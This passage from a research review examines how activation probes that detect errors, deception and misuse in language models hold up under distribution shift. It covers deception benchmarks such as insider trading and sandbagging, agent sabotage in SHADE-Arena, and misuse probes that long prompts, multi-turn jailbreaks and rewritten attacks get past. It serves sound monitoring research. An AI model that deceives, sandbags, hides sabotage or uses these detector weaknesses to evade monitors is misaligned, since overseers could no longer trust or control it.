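Internal variance consists of three numbers, two measuring how much the activations differ between layers and one measuring the uncertainty of the token probabilities. Its performance barely dropped when the format changed. Lee and Kang found a similar pattern with images, where inputs that hid the class had smaller protocol gaps. But the ranking of inputs changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B, so internal variance may transfer well on one model but not on another.

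### Prompt Embedding Probes on three datasets

A probe can also gain flexibility by changing the activations it reads. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few learned vectors into the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the model unchanged. With five vectors, PEP has about six times as many trainable parameters as the linear probe alone. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, PEP reliably beat a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of dataset and Qwen3 model. On TriviaQA with the largest model, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868.

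They then trained on two datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B.

| Withheld dataset | Linear probe | Prompt Embedding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (medical multiple choice) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K (mathematics, solved step by step) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Most of these values are close to chance, and the learned vectors clearly helped only on TriviaQA. The main same-dataset results use other language models, so the difference between the two sets of results does not exactly measure the effect of changing the protocol. The comparison also leaves out token probabilities, so it does not show whether an untrained score would have done better. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that the probes failed because the datasets differ in answer format and type of error.

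### Evidence that the direction changes

A probe could fail on a new task because the activations no longer indicate errors, or because they indicate them along a different direction. Stacey and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They compressed Llama's activations to the two dimensions that best predicted correctness on the training data, then measured the rank correlation between predictions and correctness on the test data.

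| Test dataset | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubmedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

When PubmedQA was withheld from training, the correlation was 0.62 on the training data but −0.07 on PubmedQA. Linear probes trained directly on each dataset still work, so the information is present in the model, as it was in some of the crystal networks.

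Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a linear error probe on each of seven datasets and compared the directions of the probes' weight vectors. The cosine between two probes was mostly below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, and probes transferred well between them. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports no cosine above 0.31 between any two of its three tasks in any of five models.

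"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees rather than 90. Probes fitted on limited data also have noisy weights, which lowers the cosine even if the underlying directions agree. In the main experiment by Azizian and colleagues, the cosine explained only about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC dropped between tasks.

Their stronger evidence comes from trying to build a probe for one task out of the probes for the other six. They used labelled examples from the target task to find the best weighted sum, but the result was still worse than a probe trained on the target task, so the missing direction was not simply a mixture of the known ones. Training one probe on all six other tasks also left a large gap. A more complex system that routes each answer to one of 16 small networks did no better, even with settings chosen on the target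 task.

A stricter threshold can reduce the share of wrong answers that a probe accepts, but it can also make the probe reject most correct answers. Azizian and colleagues wanted at most 30% of wrong answers to pass as correct on a withheld task. With the default threshold, 34% passed on average, and in the worst fifth of cases at least 69% did. A calibration method designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

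### Moving from the probe to the baseline

Since the probe is better on familiar questions and the baseline on unfamiliar ones, Stacey and colleagues combined them in a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It uses a shift detector, Mahalanobis distance from the training data, to decide how much to trust the error probe. For each answer:

1. Rank its distance among those of the N training examples, and divide the rank by N + 1 to get R, which is near 0 for the most typical answers and near 1 for the most unusual.
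2. Give the baseline a weight of R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The probe gets the remainder.
3. Convert both error scores to ranks within the test set, and add them using these weights.

An answer with R = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from the baseline and 30% from the probe. Any answer more unusual than the median training example gets its whole score from the baseline. Even if the test answers were as typical as the training examples, the probe's average weight would be only one eighth.

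| Short answers, PRR | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Other three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Llama, baseline | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama, hybrid | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11–0.30 |
| Gemma, baseline | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, hybrid | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The hybrid beats both of its parts on familiar data, and on Llama it also beats them when one dataset is withheld. Under larger shifts, it scores the same as the baseline because it has stopped using the probe. This is a sensible way to keep the probe from hurting the score, but it does not make the probe itself more robust. HUQ-SATMD does almost the opposite. It uses the baseline for familiar answers and adds the trained detector for unfamiliar ones, which may be why it does so badly in the last three settings.

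The hybrid's main weakness is that it depends on the baseline working. On long answers from familiar datasets, the hybrid scored 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma, while the probe alone scored 0.32 on both. The hybrid also needs the whole test set to compute its ranks, so it can't score answers as they arrive. A deployed version could compare each answer with a stored set of earlier ones, but the published results don't cover this.

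### Why earlier studies disagreed

Stacey and colleagues also surveyed 16 earlier papers on error probes and related methods. Three had no tests on new distributions, and no two of the other 13 used the same combination of test datasets. The survey distinguishes leave-one-dataset-out testing, training on one dataset of the same task, and training only on other tasks. None of the 13 papers covered all three.

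Seven papers reported that, under shift, their method beat every baseline they tried. According to the survey's table, none of the seven compared its method with both token probabilities and a simple probe on middle-layer activations. The one paper that included both baselines did not claim to beat every baseline. ProbeDrift suggests that these two baselines are the hardest to beat on short answers, so leaving either out makes a positive result easier to get.

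A method's results also depend on how far the test data is from the training data. The paper that introduced HUQ-SATMD tested it only with leave-one-dataset-out, the one form of shift in which ProbeDrift also found it strong. ProbeDrift's comparison is less fair to some other methods, such as Uhead, which was designed for single claims within a long answer but which ProbeDrift applies to whole answers.

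Some positive results probably reflect real robustness to a narrower change. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in which a model mixes up which facts in its prompt belong together. A probe fitted once still predicted these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. When two of these changed at once, it did so in five of the six. The task and the type of error stayed the same, so this result is compatible with the failures in ProbeDrift, where both could change.

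## Deception and misuse probes: what improves transfer

The hybrid method uses token probabilities instead of the error probe when an answer looks unfamiliar, but it doesn't improve the probe itself. Several groups have tried to improve probes directly. Fomin's changes to training did little for malicious-prompt probes, but other methods have worked better on probes for deception and misuse. How much these methods help against unforeseen shifts depends partly on whether their designers knew which shift they were preparing for.

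### Deception in the context and in the content

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They presented each of 306 true facts twice as the model's own answer. In one version, the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) called the model an honest assistant, and in the other a deceptive one. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained the probes on the remaining words. Those words are identical in both versions, so a probe can tell the versions apart only by detecting the effect of the system prompt.

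The table gives AUROC on facts kept out of training and on two withheld datasets. The researchers chose the layer using training data alone.

| Probe | New facts | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class averages, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference of class averages, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
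| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

In AI Liar, the context determines whether an answer is deceptive. For example, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is made of polyester. The answer is identical in both versions, but one system prompt says the shirt is cotton and the other says it isn't. In Roleplaying, the system prompt stays the same, and the content of the answer determines whether it is deceptive. For example, a student who has put off an assignment asks for an extension and either invents a grandmother's surgery or admits to procrastinating.

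The training pairs are structured like AI Liar, which probably explains much of the gap. A probe that detects only what the system prompt asked for could do well on AI Liar, but that signal is missing in Roleplaying. Even the AI Liar scores may not reflect lying itself, because the deceptive version of the T-shirt prompt also offers the assistant a high reward for making the sale. AI Liar also has only 54 examples, compared with 742 in Roleplaying. With a cutoff that flags 1% of honest answers, the best probe caught 7.8% of the lies in Roleplaying.

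An earlier probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, was trained on the same kind of pairs and scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model explains the difference, but they didn't test this. They also cite a probe for high-stakes conversations that improved only from 0.887 on an 8B model to 0.916 on a 70B one. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found no benefit from size in the Gemma 3 family. Probes trained on honest and deceptive system prompts scored 0.572 on role-play deception with the 1B model and 0.460 with the 27B one. Kumar's tests used different datasets and a different model family, so size may still matter for Llama, but that explanation is far from established.

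The other two behaviours in the study also lost accuracy. Probes for high-stakes conversations fell from 0.885–0.996 on familiar data to 0.686–0.774 on real conversations. Probes for sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's false claim, fell less, from 0.928–0.976 to 0.802–0.879, when tested on a new subject in the same sentence template. The best way to combine tokens depended on the behaviour. Reading all the tokens worked best for high stakes, where the evidence can be anywhere in the conversation, while reading the last token worked best for sycophancy, where the replies differ mainly in their final word.

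### Choosing the components a probe can use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve transfer by limiting what a probe can read. They trained on Roleplaying and tested on three other deception datasets, again with Llama-3.1-8B. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and someone asks it directly. In Sandbagging, it is told to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

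Their version of Roleplaying has one answer for each of 371 scenarios, and they dropped 140 answers that a language model graded as ambiguous. They say they follow Apollo's datasets. If Apollo also dropped the ambiguous answers, its 0.964 may be partly due to an easier test than the one Bajwa and Poesio used.

The method works with principal components of the training activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction that captures the most of the remaining variation. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100. To find out how well a probe could transfer with the right subset, they ran a search for each test dataset:

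1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each of the 100 in turn. Each time, fit a probe on Roleplaying using only the chosen components, and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset.
3. Keep the component that helps most, and repeat until none adds more than 0.001.

They scored the result on examples from the test dataset that the search had not used. The probe's weights come entirely from Roleplaying, but the search uses labels from the test dataset to choose components. The search is therefore an oracle, like the test-domain validation described by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and serves only as an upper comparison.

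The usable method does not use those labels. For each component, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the eight Roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, giving low ratings to surface cues such as habits of wording. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs. The researchers fitted the final probe on those 19.

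| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen by the oracle | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On Insider Trading Report, the judge raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the oracle's 0.929. On Sandbagging it closed 25% of the gap, and the score was still poor at 0.662. The third dataset provides little evidence either way because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 there.

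Simpler rules for choosing components did worse. Taking the components with the most variance matched the oracle only on Insider Trading Confirm, and taking those that the Roleplaying probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all the activations. A probe trained on Roleplaying scored below chance on Sandbagging even when it used the components that best separate the classes in Sandbagging. This is probably because some components separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets, but in opposite directions. The probe learns the direction from Roleplaying, so it gets those components backwards on Sandbagging, much as the linear probe fitted on shift A did on shift C.

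The judge's procedure did not use the test datasets, except perhaps indirectly through the choice of layer. Yoo and Skapars took layer 15 from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), where it had the best AUROC across domains. The choice therefore relied on transfer scores, though not necessarily on these datasets. Every row of the table uses the same layer, so it cannot explain why the judge's components beat the full activations, but it may have raised all the scores.

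The paper's lists of components suggest that each shift has its own useful subspace, which is a weaker result than its conclusion that a small transferable subspace exists. The oracle chose 13 components for Insider Trading Report and 7 for Insider Trading Confirm, with none in common. Five components were chosen for two of the three datasets, but none for all three. Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with image detectors, where the directions that helped with one outlier dataset hurt with others. A set of 19 components chosen in advance therefore has to be a compromise between shifts.

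The judge also missed some useful components. The oracle chose two of these for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. One, which the judge scored 3, contrasts talk of illness and leave with talk of project status, and sounds like a quirk of the role-play scenarios. The other, which the judge scored 6, contrasts denying something with giving details. All of these results come from one model and one training dataset with 231 usable answers, only 59 of them honest.

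### Combining the tokens of long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied misuse probes, which flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks by placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or near the end of a collection of code. They also tested the probes on conversations that become malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

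Long prompts are hard for probes mostly because averaging dilutes the scores of the harmful tokens. Suppose a probe gives each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request a score of 5 and each harmless token a score of −1. The request alone averages 5, but with 900,000 harmless tokens around it the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe weights the tokens, but this helps only to a limited extent. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens carry only a tenth of the total weight, and the score is −0.4.

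The team's MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads. It takes the highest token score from each head, instead of an average, and adds these up. In the example, the score is 5 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt has more chances of causing a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores high by accident, and independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. The team selected a compromise for further experiments. This probe calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, so a single odd token usually counts for less.

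The table gives error rates in percent. The team set the probes' cutoffs on separate validation data, with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
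| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Using ten-token windows cut the share of long attacks the probe missed from 87.9% to 3.0%, but the probe then flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked at least as well, so the new design's main advantage is its lower training cost. The activations for long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much. The new designs had no advantage on data without a shift. In a separate test on nine ordinary classification tasks, the plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983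 and the windowed one 0.979.

The team fitted the probe without long prompts but chose its design with them in mind. It had seen attention probes fail on long prompts and designed MultiMax in response, and it picked the windowed probe after comparing results on the test data. It also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to generate about 2,500 probe designs, with feedback that included errors on long prompts. The fall from 88% to 3% is much too large to come from choosing among a few designs, and it has a clear mechanism. But it shows only that the probe can handle a shift its designers were working on, which is easier than handling one they had never thought of.

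Multi-turn attacks and rewritten attacks remained hard to detect. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short attacks, and the selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training data included no rewritten attacks, and the probe missed 42.5% of them. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many, but costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. The team therefore also tried using Flash only for the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. This lowered the overall error, although the error bars are wide. It cannot catch an attack that the probe confidently rates as harmless.

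### Widening the training data

The third kind of repair is to train on more varied examples. Kumar trained a basic probe on plain answers given under honest and deceptive system prompts, and a second probe that also saw answers written like a pirate, a robot, a poet or a formal academic. Kumar then tested both on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic answers. Adding styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on these new styles from 0.916 to 0.979 with the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 with the 27B model. Sarcasm was the hardest style but improved the most, from about 0.80 to 0.93 on both models.

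Most of this improvement came with the change from layer 27 to layer 34, and the added styles contributed about 0.06. The paper describes it as a recovery from total failure because an earlier test of the 27B model, at layer 27, averaged 0.485 across all eight styles. At layer 34, which the later test used, the basic probe already averaged about 0.92.

It is also unclear whether the wider probe detects deception. In 29% to 41% of the deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. The basic probe separated these examples from honest ones as well as it separated successful lies, so it seems to detect the instruction to lie, like a probe that does well on AI Liar but not on Roleplaying. With the 27B model, a probe trained on the same data scored 0.147 on a dataset where models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Kumar tested the wider probe only on new styles,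 so those results give no reason to think it would do better on that dataset.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied the instructions instead. They wrote separate pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. On Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the topic of the facts explained only 2.5%. Adding facts about new topics would therefore improve this kind of probe very little.

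| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen with examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 |

The last row is another oracle. To check whether knowing the type of deception would be enough, Natarajan and colleagues generated new data for each of the 16 types and tested the probe designed for it. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 types but was among the best three on only 8. Matching probably helps if a developer knows what kind of lie to expect. For an unforeseen kind, the gain of 0.032 from a single probe is more relevant, but even that probe was chosen using labelled examples from the test datasets.

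More varied training examples do not always help. *Did you lie?* (2026) retrained Apollo's probe on the more varied contrasts from Natarajan and colleagues and tested both versions on 31 models. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.84 for the original and 0.81 for the new version. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that the types of lie in the training data substantially affect detection, while more flexible probes improve it only in some cases.

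Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Telling FIBS*, which uses a much larger collection of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a statement that the model should know is false. They tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a second task. The AUROC was still rising at the full training set of about 153,000 examples, and their strongest probe scored 0.987, slightly above the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. The smaller training sets drew equally from all 28 sources, so the rise reflects more examples rather than more variety.

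The probe may transfer partly because the researchers made the new situation resemble its training data. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". About three quarters of the training conversations end with a similar question and answer. With the question added, a probe for lies only has to recognise a false denial, whatever the sabotage was. On a second benchmark, with longer tasks, a general question gave too many false alarms, so the researchers asked about "a hidden side task" instead, which assumes that someone already knows what to ask about.

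### What the designers knew about each shift

| Repair | Shift in the test | Was it known in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components chosen by a judge | Insider trading; sandbagging | No, apart from the borrowed layer | AUROC 0.706 → 0.881; 0.606 → 0.662 |
| Ten-token windows | Very long prompts | Yes, the design was a response to them | Missed attacks 87.9% → 3.0% |
| Training on four more styles | Four other styles | The type was known, the styles were not | AUROC 0.921 → 0.983 (27B model) |
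| Probes matched to a type of deception | The same type in new data | Yes, the type has to be known | Better than the standard probe on 12 of 16 types |
| Training on 28 sources | Sabotage by agents | Partly, through the follow-up question | AUROC up to 0.987 |

The results use different measures and tasks, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. The fixes also address different failures. Ten-token windows help when the probe gives the harmful passage a high score but the rest of the prompt dilutes it. They would do little for a probe that fails on Roleplaying, where the answers are short and the probe responds to the wrong feature. Choosing components could help there, but it would not stop a harmful request from being diluted in an average over 900,000 tokens. A developer can tell the two failures apart by checking the scores of individual tokens in a missed example. If the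 harmful tokens score high, the fault is in how the probe combines the scores.

In the Gemini results, the ten-token windows helped mainly with one of the shifts they were not designed for, multi-turn attacks, where the miss rate fell to 26.3% from the attention probe's 35.9%. The miss rate barely changed for rewritten attacks, from 43.4% to 42.5%, and stayed at 2.4% for jailbreaks. These limited gains fit the results in *Latent Undertow*, where MultiMax ranked prompts from withheld datasets less well than an attention probe did. Broader training may help with more kinds of shift, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* warns that new types of deception may still evade detectors trained on many types.
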